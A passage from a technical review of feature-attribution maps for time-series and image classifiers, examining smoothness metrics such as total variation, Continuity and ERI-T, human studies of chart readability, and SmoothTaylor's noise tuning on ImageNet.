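| TimeREISE | 0.0267 | 0.0533 | 4.6859 | 0.2516 | 0.7510 |
| Occlusion | 0.0565 | 0.0635 | 4.6933 | 0.3342 | 0.6653 |
| Feature ablation | 0.0838 | 0.0638 | 4.6867 | 0.3295 | 0.6514 |
| Guided Backpropagation | 0.0977 | 0.1172 | 4.6901 | 0.3220 | 0.6556 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.1087 | 0.1448 | 4.6952 | 0.3348 | 0.5989 |
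| LIME | 0.1263 | 0.2182 | 4.6842 | 0.3393 | 0.6117 |

TimeREISE's lead in smoothness is largest on long recordings. On the road-surface dataset, which has 4,201 time steps, its mean difference is 0.0008, so the differences within one map add up to about 3.4. A full peak, rising from 0 to 1 and falling back, adds 2, so this is less than two full peaks. The sum for Integrated Gradients is about 204, or roughly 100 peaks if its maps have the same range.

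The scores also depend on the network. On UWaveGesture, feature ablation gave rougher maps than Integrated Gradients with AlexNet (0.0601 against 0.0508) but much smoother ones with InceptionTime (0.0216 against 0.0816). A ranking of methods by Continuity on one network may therefore not hold for another.

**Robustness.** The six methods rank in the same order on sensitivity as on Continuity, and Mercier and colleagues note the strong correlation. But methods with similar Continuity can differ widely in sensitivity. In *Time to Focus*, GradientShap and Integrated Gradients had almost equal Continuity, but GradientShap's sensitivity averaged 0.93 and Integrated Gradients' averaged 0.10. GradientShap relies on random samples, so it can give a different map each time, even if each map is fairly smooth.

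**Infidelity.** The near-identical infidelity scores are weak evidence that smoothing preserves accuracy, because this measure barely distinguishes good maps from bad ones. On UWaveGesture in *Time to Focus*, the infidelity of Dynamask and Integrated Gradients differed by only 2 per cent, although Dynamask had to restore five times as much data to recover the predictions. The averages in the table also depend mostly on two datasets, which contribute almost nine-tenths of the total.

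**Deletion and insertion.** These tests do separate TimeREISE from the other methods. It has the best average on both, although Mercier and colleagues had warned that continuous maps may do worse on insertion. One dataset, FaceDetection, inflates the lead: TimeREISE's insertion score there is 0.9968, although the network classifies only 68 per cent of the complete recordings correctly. Without FaceDetection, TimeREISE still leads on deletion, but by less, averaging 0.267 against 0.318 to 0.327 for the other methods.

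It is unclear how much of this lead comes from smoothness. TimeREISE hides many parts of a recording at once, which resembles the deletion test more closely than hiding one window at a time does. Among the other five methods, smoother maps do little better on deletion. LIME's Continuity score is more than twice that of occlusion, but their deletion scores are nearly the same.

### Where the smoothest map did worst

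TimeREISE has the best Continuity score on all 17 datasets and the best deletion score on 13 of them. On two of the other four, HandOutlines and NonInvasiveFetalECG, it has the worst deletion score of the six methods. HandOutlines stores the outline of a hand as a series of 2,709 steps, and NonInvasiveFetalECG contains heart recordings of 750 steps in 42 classes.

| Dataset and method | Continuity | Sensitivity | Deletion | Insertion |
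|---|---|---|---|---|
| HandOutlines, TimeREISE | 0.0015 | 0.1175 | 0.3485 | 0.3607 |
| HandOutlines, other five | 0.0106–0.1501 | 0.0743–0.1545 | 0.3107–0.3153 | 0.3201–0.3911 |
| NonInvasiveFetalECG, TimeREISE | 0.0043 | 0.1570 | 0.0894 | 0.4333 |
| NonInvasiveFetalECG, other five | 0.0197–0.1603 | 0.0869–0.1564 | 0.0405–0.0462 | 0.0654–0.2503 |

On the fetal recordings, the smoothest maps were also the least robust, by a very small margin, but they had by far the best insertion score. A possible explanation is that TimeREISE found the broad regions the network uses but missed the few exact points whose removal changes the prediction fastest.

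HandOutlines is weaker evidence. The network is right on 95 per cent of complete outlines, but its accuracy averages only about a third, whether the program removes the important points first or adds them first. It seems to fail on almost any partly blanked outline, so the order of the points hardly matters.

The other two exceptions are the road-surface datasets, where TimeREISE came fourth and fifth on deletion. The four exceptions include the three datasets with the longest recordings, so coarse masks may lose more relevant detail when recordings are long. However, TimeREISE was clearly best on UWaveGesture, whose recordings have 945 steps, and four exceptions are too few to establish when smoothing does harm.

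### Anomalies at a single point

The Anomaly dataset allows a direct test of whether smooth maps can be accurate, because its creators know what a correct map should show. Each synthetic recording has 50 steps and three channels, and one extreme value is enough to make it anomalous.

Mercier and colleagues show the maps for one such recording. All six methods score the peak highest, but occlusion and TimeREISE also highlight the steps around it. The researchers defend this, arguing that changing the neighbouring points would influence the peak. This is reasonable if the network recognises a peak by how far it rises above its surroundings. But TimeREISE's masks usually hide the neighbours together with the peak, so the neighbours' scores would rise even if the network didn't use those points. The spread of the scores is therefore not evidence that the neighbours matter.

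A wider peak doesn't get a better Continuity score here either. A single spike of height 1 has a total of 2, which averages to about 0.014 over the 147 pairs of neighbouring steps in the three channels. TimeREISE averages 0.0473 on this dataset, and feature ablation averages 0.1163. A perfectly sharp map of one anomaly would score better than both, so the other methods must score worse because of noise elsewhere in the recording rather than the sharpness of the peak.

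### The claim about readers

Neither study tested whether people find continuous maps easier to understand. *Time to Focus* asserts that they do, and recommends perturbation methods when a person will inspect the result. It argues that when a window has many important points and a few unimportant ones, it might be better to mark the whole window as important. This would simplify the map but mislabel the few unimportant points.

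Mercier and colleagues conclude that TimeREISE's maps "require significantly less effort to be interpreted". They cite a 2020 study by Abdul and colleagues, which measured the cognitive load of reading line charts of a model's behaviour, not attribution maps over a recording.

Schlegel and Keim (2023), in *Introducing the Attribution Stability Indicator*, observe that researchers mostly judge time-series attributions by computational measures alone, and they call for people to examine the attributions more closely too. Their own indicator is also computational and combines four quantities: whether removing the highlighted points flips the prediction, how far the class probabilities move, how much the map changes, and how little the recording changes. They want the map to change when the prediction flips, because the network is then predicting a different class.

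### ERI-T: drift from one time step to the next

Sengupta and colleagues proposed a related score in 2026, called ERI-T, for models that process a sequence step by step. If E(x_t) is the list of attribution scores at time t and d is a distance between two such lists, then

ERI-T = 1 / (1 + average of d(E(x_t), E(x_{t+1})) over all consecutive steps).

An ERI-T score of 1 means that the explanation never changes. Suppose each E(x_t) lists the scores of all channels at one time step of a single map, and d is the sum of absolute differences. The average in the formula is then total variation divided by the number of transitions, so ERI-T and Continuity carry the same information. But each E(x_t) can also be a complete explanation of a new prediction, such as an hourly forecast of electricity demand. ERI-T then measures how steady the explanations are from hour to hour, and each one could still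 be very fragmented.

Sengupta and colleagues expect explanations to change smoothly only while the system is in a stable state, and accept sudden changes at anomalies or when the system enters a new regime. But their formula lowers the score for any change. Suppose that halfway through a ten-step sequence, the explanation correctly moves all its weight from one feature to another. Measured as a sum of absolute differences, the distance at that transition is 2, so the average over the nine transitions is 0.22 and ERI-T falls to 0.82. An explanation that wrongly stayed the same throughout would score 1.

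Their own experiments show that this problem is serious. On a synthetic benchmark, they measured usefulness by how well a linear model could predict the target from the highest-ranked features (R², where 1 is perfect).

| Explanation | ERI-T | Usefulness (R²) |
|---|---|---|
| Same scores for every input | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| Average attribution | 1.00 | 0.23 |
| Depends only on the label | 0.63 | 0.73 |
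| Gradient × input | 0.21 | 0.87 |

The explanations in this table rank in opposite orders on usefulness and ERI-T. Sengupta and colleagues conclude that reliability is necessary but not sufficient for a useful explanation, yet the most useful explanation here has the lowest ERI-T score. They also deny that their measures reward smoothness as such, although the appendix defining ERI-T is titled "Temporal Smoothness".

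On real data from brain recordings, movement and Norwegian electricity demand, random explanations drifted less over time than those from Integrated Gradients and three other standard methods. For electricity demand, the published drifts correspond to an ERI-T of 0.99 for random explanations and 0.51 for Integrated Gradients. A high ERI-T therefore doesn't by itself show that an explanation contains information about the model.

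### What other recent benchmarks score

Total variation along the time axis is not a standard measure in time-series evaluation, and the name Continuity usually refers to something else. *Software Frameworks for Explainable AI in Time Series Classification* (2026) compares three evaluation toolkits. Only Quantus has a metric called Continuity, and the review lists it among the metrics that perturb the input. *No Single Metric Tells the Whole Story* (2026) uses the word for robustness.

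Several newer benchmarks check whether a map points to the right place. *xaitimesynth* (2026) describes a software package that plants a known pattern in synthetic recordings and measures how well the attributions overlap with it. One of its metrics is the share of the total attribution that falls inside the correct window. If the window covers steps 3 to 5, a map that highlights exactly those steps gets 100 per cent. The hump 0, ⅓, ⅔, 1, ⅔, ⅓, 0, 0 gets 78 per cent, even though the two maps have the same total variation. The package also has more lenient metrics. The hump passes a check that its highest score lies inside the window, and its three highest scores are all at the correct steps. When the correct locations are known, *CoLaX* (2026) also measures overlap with them. Otherwise, it tracks how the classifier's performance falls as the least important stretches are removed.

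Jagged maps can score well on tests of faithfulness. *TIMING* (2025) proposes a test that removes points in order of importance and adds up the size of the change in the prediction at each step, so positive and negative effects do not cancel out. On this test, ordinary Integrated Gradients outperformed more recent methods designed for time series, although its maps were among the more fragmented in TimeREISE's comparison.

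Recent papers that score smoothness over time apply it to other objects. *A Quantitative Evaluation Framework for Temporal Explainability in Echocardiographic Video Segmentation* (2026) correlates the Grad-CAM heatmaps of consecutive frames in heart ultrasound videos, which is closer to ERI-T than to Continuity. *NVExplain* (2026) counts jitter and changes of direction in a forecasting model's internal states. *Counterfactual Explanation for Multivariate Time Series Forecasting with Exogenous Variables* (2025) scores the smoothness of altered inputs, because a realistic input such as a controllable setting rarely jumps from one moment to the next.

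*Time series saliency maps* (2025) questions whether neighbouring time steps are the right units, since they need not belong to one meaningful concept. For example, a label may depend on a frequency. Suppose a linear model detects a sine wave by multiplying the recording by a matching wave and summing the products. For a recording of ten full cycles, Integrated Gradients with a baseline of zero gives a map with 20 humps, because the signal returns to zero twice per cycle. If each hump has a height of 1, the total variation is 40. If the features are frequencies instead of time steps, the map for the same model and recording has a single peak and a total variation of 2.

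## Line charts: what readers found hard

Mercier and colleagues cite *COGAM* (Abdul, von der Weth and colleagues, 2020) on cognitive load. Participants in that study read charts of how a model's estimate of house prices changes with each feature, such as the student–teacher ratio in local schools. The horizontal axis shows the possible values of one feature, and the vertical axis shows that feature's contribution to the price. An attribution map instead scores the parts of a single input.

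The curves come from a generalised additive model (GAM), which makes a prediction by adding up the values from one curve per feature. A reader who knows all the curves can work out any prediction, but a dozen wiggly curves are hard to take in. *COGAM* proposes a way to measure and reduce that difficulty.

### Visual chunks

Abdul and colleagues measure the burden a curve places on readers by counting its "visual chunks", the stretches between trend reversals. A curve that rises, falls and rises again has two reversals and three chunks, while one that only rises has a single chunk, however steep it is.

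Total variation equals the number of chunks multiplied by their average height, because each rise or fall adds its height to the sum. Three chunks of height 1 and thirty chunks of height 0.1 both have a total of 3.

The paper never defines or computes a sum of differences between neighbouring points. To smooth a curve f, Abdul and colleagues use a different penalty:

λ ∫ f″(t)² dt

Here f″ is the second derivative, which measures how fast the slope changes, and λ sets the strength of the smoothing. A straight line has no penalty, however steep it is. If a sine wave has twice as many cycles in the same width, its total variation doubles, but this penalty grows 16-fold. So the paper can support the general idea that people find less wiggly curves easier to read, but it does not test total variation.

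Smoothing is only one of the paper's three simplifications. The method also drops the least informative features and replaces straight or nearly straight curves with "lollipops". Each lollipop is a dot in a single bar chart, and its distance from the axis gives the curve's slope.

### Reading time, recall and accuracy

Abdul and colleagues first calibrated their count against reading time. They made 27 sets of charts with 4, 8 or 12 features and different mixtures of curves, straight lines and lollipops. They recruited people on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, and 305 of the 1,318 who attempted the survey passed the screening. Each participant studied one set for as long as they liked, knowing that it would disappear before the questions.

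A statistical model of the logarithm of reading time explained about a third of the variation (R² = 0.34). Each chunk of a curve added 0.039 to the logarithm, and each straight-line chart added 0.071. Abdul and colleagues had not expected a chunk to add less than a straight line, and they suggest that readers process several chunks together. But the curves had about 3.4 chunks each, so a whole curve added about 0.13, nearly twice as much as a straight line.

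This experiment can't show how much one extra reversal slows reading. The number of chunks per curve hardly varied, so the number of chunks in a set rose almost in proportion to the number of curves. When the model included both numbers, each curve added 0.385 and each chunk subtracted 0.073. Taken literally, the negative figure would mean that extra reversals make a curve quicker to read. Abdul and colleagues obtained their positive figure of 0.039 by assuming a fixed ratio of curves to chunks and merging the two effects.

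The main study compared three explanations of the house-price model: lollipops only, curves only, and a hybrid of the two. The paper gives the number of participants as 398, though its three groups add up to 381. The results depended on what the participants had to do:

- **Reading time.** The curves took longest to read. The hybrid and the lollipops did not differ significantly.
- **Recall.** Participants redrew the charts from memory, and the researchers turned each drawing into a model and compared its predictions with those of the original. People who had seen only curves did worst. One of the participants said that some factors were hard to remember because they looked much like random noise.
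- **Recognition.** All three groups were equally good at matching features to charts, with an average of 3.16 out of 4.
- **Self-rated effort.** The groups did not differ significantly here either. The average was 5.77 on a seven-point scale, and Abdul and colleagues suspect that everyone found the task demanding.
- **Working out changes.** With the charts back in view, participants estimated how much the price would change if a feature moved from one value to another. The curves gave the most accurate answers and the lollipops the least accurate.

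The paper is inconsistent about which explanation people found easiest to understand. The lollipops and the hybrid ranked above the curves in its statistical test, but the lollipops are described as the hardest in its summary.

Abdul and colleagues conclude that explanations with a lower cognitive load help people form more accurate mental models. The recall scores support this, but the answers about price changes are evidence against it, since participants answered best with the explanation that took longest to read. Neither result isolates the effect of smoothness, because the group with only curves had more line charts to read as well as more reversals, and the lollipops required mental multiplication, which several participants complained about.

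### Graph length against the number of kinks

A later study, *Quantifying Visual Properties of GAM Shape Plots* (Kruschel, Bohlen and colleagues, 2024), comes much closer to testing how total variation affects readers. It compared several measures of a curve with people's ratings of mental effort. One measure was graph length, the distance a pen travels when drawing the line.

Graph length is closely related to total variation. Suppose a chart has a width of 1 and the line consists of short straight segments. A segment that moves Δx across and Δy up or down has a length of √(Δx² + Δy²), which is at least |Δy| and at most Δx + |Δy|. The horizontal steps of all the segments add up to 1, so

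TV ≤ length ≤ TV + 1.

A staircase is the longest line possible for a given total variation, because every part of it is horizontal or vertical. An even zigzag with ten full-height strokes has a total variation of 10 and a length of about 10.05. The relative difference between the two measures is largest on very smooth charts, such as a flat line, which has a total variation of 0 and a length of 1. The measures can rank two charts differently only if the charts' total variations differ by less than 1.

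Kruschel and colleagues generated 1,120 curves with three types of GAM on 20 real datasets, and selected 144 that covered a wide range of shapes. They standardised the axes and removed all labels, so participants saw only the shape. They recruited 83 people and kept the 57 who got a perfect score on a chart-reading test. Participants rated the mental effort of individual charts from 1 to 9, ranked sets of 16 charts, and chose the more demanding chart in each of eight pairs. At least 12 people rated each chart, and the researchers averaged their ratings.

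The table compares the measures. Kinks are local peaks and troughs, polynomial degree is the lowest degree at which a polynomial fits the curve well, and kink spacing is the average distance between kinks. The last row uses the participants' average ratings as a benchmark.

| Measure | Variance in ratings explained | Variance explained, log scale | Correlation with rankings | Pairs right | Pairs wrong | Ties |
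|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number of kinks | 73.2% | 86.4% | 0.755 | 75.4% | 15.6% | 9.0% |
| Visual chunks | 69.1% | 85.7% | 0.677 | 70.6% | 23.7% | 5.7% |
| Graph length | 61.2% | 69.4% | 0.688 | 78.3% | 21.7% | 0% |
| Polynomial degree | 57.5% | 73.5% | 0.717 | 73.9% | 17.8% | 8.3% |
| Kink spacing | 48.4% | 69.5% | 0.608 | 71.3% | 19.1% | 9.6% |
| Average rating | – | – | 0.760 | 80.3% | 17.5% | 2.2% |

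Graph length is a reasonable guide to perceived effort, which supports using total variation. But the number of kinks predicts the ratings and rankings better and is just as easy to compute.

Graph length matched the participants' choice most often because two lines almost never have exactly the same length, whereas they often have the same number of kinks. Graph length therefore always gave a prediction, which was wrong in 21.7 per cent of pairs, compared with 15.6 per cent for kinks. When the numbers of kinks differed, participants chose the chart with more kinks 83 per cent of the time. If a coin flip settled the ties, kinks would match the participants' choice in about 80 per cent of all pairs, slightly more than graph length.

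Kinks and chunks should give almost identical results, since k kinks divide a line into k + 1 chunks. The better results for kinks are more likely to come from differences in how Kruschel and colleagues' two computer programs treat details such as flat stretches than from a real advantage of kinks. Kruschel and colleagues argue that these results challenge the focus on visual chunks in earlier research, but on the log scale the two measures explain nearly the same share of the variance.

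The log scale helps because each additional kink matters less than the one before. The fitted formula is

predicted effort = 1.724 + 1.377 × ln(1 + number of kinks).

A second kink adds 0.56 points to a curve's predicted effort, while a twelfth adds only 0.11. The predicted effort is 3.9 for a curve with 4 kinks and 7.1 for one with 50.

The number of kinks and the total variation can rank two lines in opposite orders. Suppose one line goes from the bottom of the chart to the top and back, twice. It has 3 kinks and a total variation of 4. A second line climbs from the bottom to the top once, but with 20 small dips of 0.05. It has 40 kinks and a total variation of only 3. The second line is smoother by total variation, but the formula gives it a predicted effort of 6.8, against 3.6 for the first. This may overstate the difference, because the formula counts a barely visible dip as much as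 a full swing, and a reader might just see a slightly rough upward trend.

The percentages should be treated with some caution. Kruschel and colleagues chose their measures partly by how well they correlated with perceived complexity, then introduced the log scale because it corrected errors in the first fit. They also predicted average ratings, which vary less than the ratings of individual readers. The ratings measure perceived effort rather than understanding, though in a preliminary analysis, charts with a higher predicted effort also led more participants to misread values.

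### Why reversals cost effort

Research on reversals predates explainable AI. Carswell, Emery and Lonon (1993) let people study simple line graphs for as long as they liked and then write down what they saw (*Stimulus complexity and information integration in the spontaneous interpretations of line graphs*). The number of trend reversals was the main factor in how long people studied a graph. More reversals led people to write about local details, while symmetrical or straight lines led them to describe the overall pattern.

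Surprisingly, adding data points also made the descriptions more global. Carswell and colleagues suggest that when there are too many points to hold in working memory, readers stop reading them one by one and look for the general shape. Readers of an attribution map over a long recording may do the same.

The usual explanation for why reversals make line charts harder to read draws on Gestalt psychology, which studies how people group what they see into wholes. People tend to see connected marks as one object and to expect a line to continue in its current direction. According to *Making Sense of Time-Series Data* (Harold, Coventry and colleagues, 2015), people see a line as one object because it is connected, but the visual system may divide a complicated line into parts where it bends most sharply. Each stretch without a reversal then becomes one unit in the reader's mental picture, and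 combining these units to see a long-term trend takes effort.

Working memory limits how many chunks a reader can hold at once. In NUS Computing's *Human-centred explainable AI* (2020), Brian Lim, the senior researcher on *COGAM*, compares visual chunks to the groups of digits that help people remember a telephone number.

An experiment with bar charts supports the idea that grouping matters even when the data stay the same. In *Graph Structure Supports Graph Description*, Katz, Xi and colleagues drew each of four datasets in two ways, with the bars in either a few large groups or many small ones. They counted each group as a chunk, so "chunk" means something different here than it does for line charts. The 39 students took an average of 5.5 seconds to start describing the charts with fewer groups, and 6.8 seconds for the charts with more. Professional raters also scored the spoken descriptions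 of the charts with fewer groups slightly higher (47.7 against 46.1, on a scale from 20 to 60).

Harold and colleagues showed 12 students a real chart of spring snow cover in the Northern Hemisphere from 1922 to 2012. Snow cover fell over the period as a whole but jumped up and down from year to year. Only five students mentioned the downward trend. Of the other seven, five described the short-term fluctuations.

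How hard a jagged line is to read depends partly on what the reader is looking for. In a second experiment, some participants first read a warning that extreme points can obscure the long-term trend. Everyone then studied graphs and judged whether a second graph was the same. Without the warning, people were worse at detecting a change in the overall slope than a change in the size of the fluctuations, scoring 0.25 for slope and 0.67 for fluctuations on a scale where 0 means guessing. With the warning, the scores were about equal, at 0.50 for slope and 0.48 for fluctuations.

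### Regular patterns and the right amount of smoothing

A regular wave has many reversals but is easy to describe. The sequence 0, 1, 0, 1, 0, 1, 0, 1 has a total variation of 7 and more reversals than the irregular sequence 0, 1, 1, 0, 1, 0, 0, 1, which has a total variation of 5. Yet a reader can summarise the regular sequence as "up and down" and can't summarise the irregular one as briefly. An attribution map over a recording of 20 heartbeats could also have many reversals but be easy to describe if the network relies on the same part of every beat.

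Ryan, Mosca and colleagues (2018), in *At a Glance*, considered "flattened signal length", a measure close to graph length, but rejected it because it can rate a sine wave as more complex than random data, although the random data look more complex. They chose approximate entropy instead, which compares short stretches of the line with one another. The entropy is low if similar stretches usually continue in the same way, and high if they usually diverge.

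In one experiment, 47 people saw a noisy chart for half a second and had to say whether its underlying shape was a rise, a fall, a peak or a trough. Accuracy fell from close to 100 per cent for the cleanest charts to about 50 per cent for the noisiest, compared with 25 per cent for guessing. This shows that noise makes the shape of a line harder to see, but we can't tell from it which measure best captures the difficulty, because adding noise also raises the total variation and the number of kinks.

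Another experiment suggests that people remember a line as smoother than it was. Participants saw a chart for a fifth of a second and then tried to pick it out from a pair. They tended to choose the less complex chart, even when it was the wrong one. Ryan and colleagues suspect that people take in only the outline during a brief look.

Smoothing a chart should help readers who mainly want the outline, and Rong and Bailis found that it does, up to a point. They tested ASAP, their automatic smoothing system, on 700 Mechanical Turk workers. Each worker read a description of an unusual event and picked which of five regions of a chart showed it. ASAP's charts improved accuracy by 21 per cent and reduced response time by 24 per cent compared with the raw data.

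The experiment included "oversmoothed" charts, which averaged each point over a quarter of the series. On four of the five datasets, readers answered less accurately with these than with ASAP's charts. They did better with the oversmoothed chart only on a 248-year record of English temperatures, where the event was a warming trend lasting decades. The best amount of smoothing depended on how long the event lasted. Someone who smooths an attribution map usually doesn't know how wide the important region is, because the map is meant to show that.

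### From line charts to heatmaps

These findings apply most directly to a time-series attribution map plotted as a line. TimeREISE, for example, would probably score well on the number of kinks as well as on total variation. With a single grid of points ten steps apart, a map of 140 steps could have only about 13 kinks, while a map of random scores of the same length would have about 92. The formula from Kruschel and colleagues gives a predicted effort of 5.4 for the first map and 8.0 for the second. Real TimeREISE maps can have more than 13 kinks, and no one has checked the formula on attribution maps.

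Unlike line charts, heatmaps show scores as colours instead of heights, so they have no visible line or slope. A drop from 1 to 0.95 is a reversal in the data, but the two colours may look the same. Abdul and colleagues say that a measure of cognitive load for coloured heatmaps that show how two features interact would have to consider how people perceive two-dimensional areas and small differences in colour. Ryan and colleagues describe the complexity of other kinds of chart as an open problem.

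It is also unclear what would count as a reversal in an image. Suppose a heatmap highlights a thin ring 100 pixels across. Most rows of pixels that cross the ring do so twice, which gives two peaks with a dip between them, or three reversals per row. A row-by-row count would give nearly 300 reversals for a shape that a viewer sees as a single object.

The reader's task is also different with a heatmap. The *COGAM* participants had to memorise a dozen relationships, and the students in the snow-cover experiment had to notice a trend. Someone looking at a heatmap usually wants to find the important regions, with the image still in view. Many separate spots might slow that search, but they might also be the regions the reader needs to find.

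## Image classifiers: scoring noise on ImageNet

Gradient maps of photographs are often noisy, with bright pixels scattered across the picture. Goh and colleagues scored attribution maps on faithfulness and on this noise, which they measured with total variation. They used both scores to compare Integrated Gradients with their own method, SmoothTaylor, on photographs from ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled images. SmoothTaylor did better on both, but when they tuned it for smoothness alone, its maps became much worse at picking out the regions that affected the network's output.

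### How SmoothTaylor makes a map

SmoothTaylor compares the image x with many noisy copies z of it. The score of pixel i is the average, over all copies, of

(x_i − z_i) × ∂f(z)/∂x_i.

By Taylor's theorem, each product estimates how much pixel i contributes to the difference between the network's outputs at x and z. The user chooses the number of copies and the noise level σ, the standard deviation of the noise.

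Goh and colleagues wanted to avoid the fixed baseline of Integrated Gradients, which makes dark pixels score near zero when the baseline is black. SmoothTaylor avoids this problem because its reference points are chosen at random around the image.

On a linear model, however, every score approaches zero as the number of copies grows, even for pixels with large weights. The derivative is the same at every copy, while the difference x_i − z_i is positive as often as negative. SmoothTaylor's scores therefore depend on how the gradient changes around the image, whereas SmoothGrad averages the gradient itself.

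### Total variation at several scales

Goh and colleagues start with the average total variation of the full-size map, after the clipping and rescaling described earlier. They then measure ever smaller copies of the map:

1. Blur the map slightly, shrink it by a factor of 1.5 and compute the average total variation again.
2. Repeat until the map is smaller than 30 by 30 pixels. A map that starts 224 pixels wide shrinks to roughly 149, 100, 66, 44 and 30.
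3. Average the results over all images, plot them against the scale and take the area under the curve.

The smaller copies matter because pixel-level noise dominates the full-size score. The chessboard of single pixels from the earlier example scores about 2 at full size, but one round of blurring turns it into an almost even grey, which adds very little. A chessboard with squares 28 pixels wide scores only 0.06 at full size but about 0.3 in the copy 44 pixels wide, where each square is between five and six pixels across. The area under the curve therefore penalises coarse patches as well as fine noise, so a map enlarged from a small grid loses some of its advantage.

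### The perturbation test

The second score is a variant of the deletion test. A program ranks windows of 15 by 15 pixels by their average absolute attribution and fills the 30 highest-ranked windows, one after another, with random values. At each step it tries 50 random fills and keeps the one with the median effect. The windows don't overlap, and together cover about 13 per cent of the image. The score is the area under the curve of the network's output as a fraction of its original output. Lower scores are better, and a score of 21 means that the network kept about 70 per cent of its original output on average.

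This test is almost insensitive to fine detail. A window filled with a single-pixel chessboard of zeros and ones has nearly the same average as a window filled evenly with ½, so the program ranks them alike. Removing such noise from a map lowers its total variation but barely changes its score on this test.

Goh and colleagues preferred numerical scores to visual inspection partly because people are biased towards simple explanations, while deep networks may be very complex. Total variation has the same bias, since it gives simple maps better scores whatever the network does, and only the perturbation test can correct for this.

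### Results with fixed noise

The experiment used the first 1,000 images of the ImageNet validation set and two pretrained classifiers, DenseNet121 and ResNet152. Integrated Gradients took 50 steps along each path, starting from either a black image or random noise. Lower values are better throughout the table, and "variation" is the area under the multi-scale curve.

| Method | DenseNet121 variation | DenseNet121 perturbation | ResNet152 variation | ResNet152 perturbation |
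|---|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated Gradients, black baseline | 1.52 | 23.63 | 1.51 | 22.87 |
| Integrated Gradients, 1 noise baseline | 1.62 | 21.51 | 1.54 | 21.05 |
| Integrated Gradients, 20 noise baselines | 1.39 | 21.43 | 1.32 | 21.02 |
| SmoothTaylor, σ = 0.5, 10 copies | 1.55 | 21.74 | 1.43 | 21.43 |
| SmoothTaylor, σ = 0.5, 100 copies | 1.23 | 21.25 | 1.14 | 21.00 |
| SmoothTaylor, σ = 0.5, 200 copies | 1.16 | 21.13 | 1.07 | 20.86 |

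SmoothTaylor's maps are clearly smoother than those from Integrated Gradients, but its lead on the perturbation test is large only when Integrated Gradients uses a black baseline. Replacing the black image with a single noise image improved Integrated Gradients' score on DenseNet121 from 23.63 to 21.51, and it made the maps rougher. When Integrated Gradients uses 20 noise baselines, SmoothTaylor leads by 0.3 or less, about one per cent of the network's original score.

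Increasing the number of copies from 10 to 200 made the maps both smoother and better at finding important regions. The noise level has a more complicated effect, as the next table shows for 100 copies.

| Noise level σ | DenseNet121 variation | DenseNet121 perturbation | ResNet152 variation | ResNet152 perturbation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0001 | 1.79 | 23.45 | 1.55 | 23.00 |
| 0.01 | 1.57 | 23.90 | 1.23 | 23.46 |
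| 0.1 | 1.43 | 22.03 | 1.22 | 21.44 |
| 0.3 | 1.28 | 21.24 | 1.20 | 20.83 |
| 0.5 | 1.23 | 21.25 | 1.14 | 21.00 |
| 0.7 | 1.20 | 21.39 | 1.08 | 21.37 |
| 1 | 1.17 | 21.88 | 1.04 | 22.16 |
| 2 | 1.19 | 23.54 | 1.27 | 24.48 |

Between 0.1 and 0.3, more noise improves both scores. From 0.3 to 1, the maps keep getting smoother while the perturbation score gets worse on both networks. At 2, both scores are worse than at 1. (Goh and colleagues write that total variation seems to increase with the noise level, but their own figures fall at every step from 0.1 to 1.)

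Similarly smooth maps can also differ greatly in quality. On ResNet152, noise levels of 0.01 and 0.1 give almost the same total variation (1.23 and 1.22) but perturbation scores of 23.46 and 21.44.

### Why averaging helps at first

More copies help because they reduce random error. *Value bounds and Convergence Analysis for Averages of LRP attributions* (2025) treats methods of this kind as averages over m independently drawn samples. The random error shrinks in proportion to 1/√m, so going from 10 copies to 200 cuts it by a factor of about 4.5, while the next 200 would cut it by only a further 30 per cent. Because this error comes from the sampling rather than the network, removing it makes the map both smoother and more accurate.

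Raising the noise level changes what the map describes. The classifiers are built from rectifier units, so they divide the space of possible images into zones in which the output is a linear function of the pixels. The gradient is constant within a zone and can change abruptly at its border. With very little noise, most copies stay in the same zone as the original image, so averaging their gradients cannot cancel fluctuations between zones. In SmoothTaylor, if all copies share one gradient, the map is that gradient with each pixel multiplied by its own random number, which probably explains the very rough maps at σ = 0.0001.

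With moderate noise, the noisy copies fall in many zones, so the fluctuations cancel and the broader trend remains. With a lot of noise, the copies no longer resemble the photograph, and the map shows how the network responds to heavily corrupted pictures. Sarpong and Commey describe the noise level in SmoothGrad as a trade-off between locality and stability. Unlike total variation, the perturbation test penalises a loss of locality, because it starts from the original photograph.

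This account assumes that fluctuations between zones are mostly noise, but Goh and colleagues concede that the scattered pixels may reflect how the network's gradients actually behave.

### Choosing the noise level for each image

The size of the linear zones varies from image to image, so Goh and colleagues argue that the noise level should vary too. Their procedure, adaptive noising, starts with a noise level equal to the average absolute pixel value. It tries a slightly higher level, then a slightly lower one if the score gets worse. It takes smaller steps whenever the score stops improving, and runs for at most 20 rounds. They ran the search twice with 150 copies, once to minimise the perturbation score and once to minimise total variation.

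| Noise level | DenseNet121 variation | DenseNet121 perturbation | ResNet152 variation | ResNet152 perturbation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed at 0.5 | 1.19 | 21.20 | 1.10 | 20.95 |
| Chosen for the perturbation test | 1.14 | 19.55 | 1.05 | 19.30 |
| Chosen for smoothness | 0.99 | 22.14 | 0.85 | 22.52 |

Tuning for the perturbation test improved both scores, while tuning for smoothness gave the smoothest maps of the whole experiment but a worse perturbation score than any of the nine fixed settings in the main comparison. On DenseNet121, the smoothness-tuned maps had 13 per cent less total variation than the perturbation-tuned ones, but filling their top windows lowered the network's output by about a quarter on average, compared with a third. On ResNet152, they had 19 per cent less total variation and a perturbation score 3.2 points worse, compared with 2.6 points worse on DenseNet121.

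With a single noise baseline, Integrated Gradients produced the roughest maps in the main comparison (1.62 on DenseNet121 and 1.54 on ResNet152). These maps still identified important regions better than the smoothest SmoothTaylor maps did, scoring 21.51 against 22.14 on DenseNet121 and 21.05 against 22.52 on ResNet152, where lower is better.

Each search was judged on the same measure it had optimised, so part of each headline gain may come from fitting the noise level to that measure. The score on the other measure is more informative. Tuning for the perturbation test also made the maps slightly smoother, but tuning for smoothness clearly worsened the perturbation score. Goh and colleagues conclude that adaptive noising is preferable to constant noise, but their results support this only for the version tuned on the perturbation test.

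That version also takes more computation. Each candidate noise level requires 30 steps with 50 random fills each, or 1,500 runs of the network, on top of computing the map. Total variation needs no further runs, so users may be tempted to tune on it instead. Many do not tune at all. *Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models* (2025), for instance, follows the original recommendations and applies SmoothGrad with about 50 copies and noise of 5 to 20 per cent of the pixel range.

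### Calibrate to Interpret

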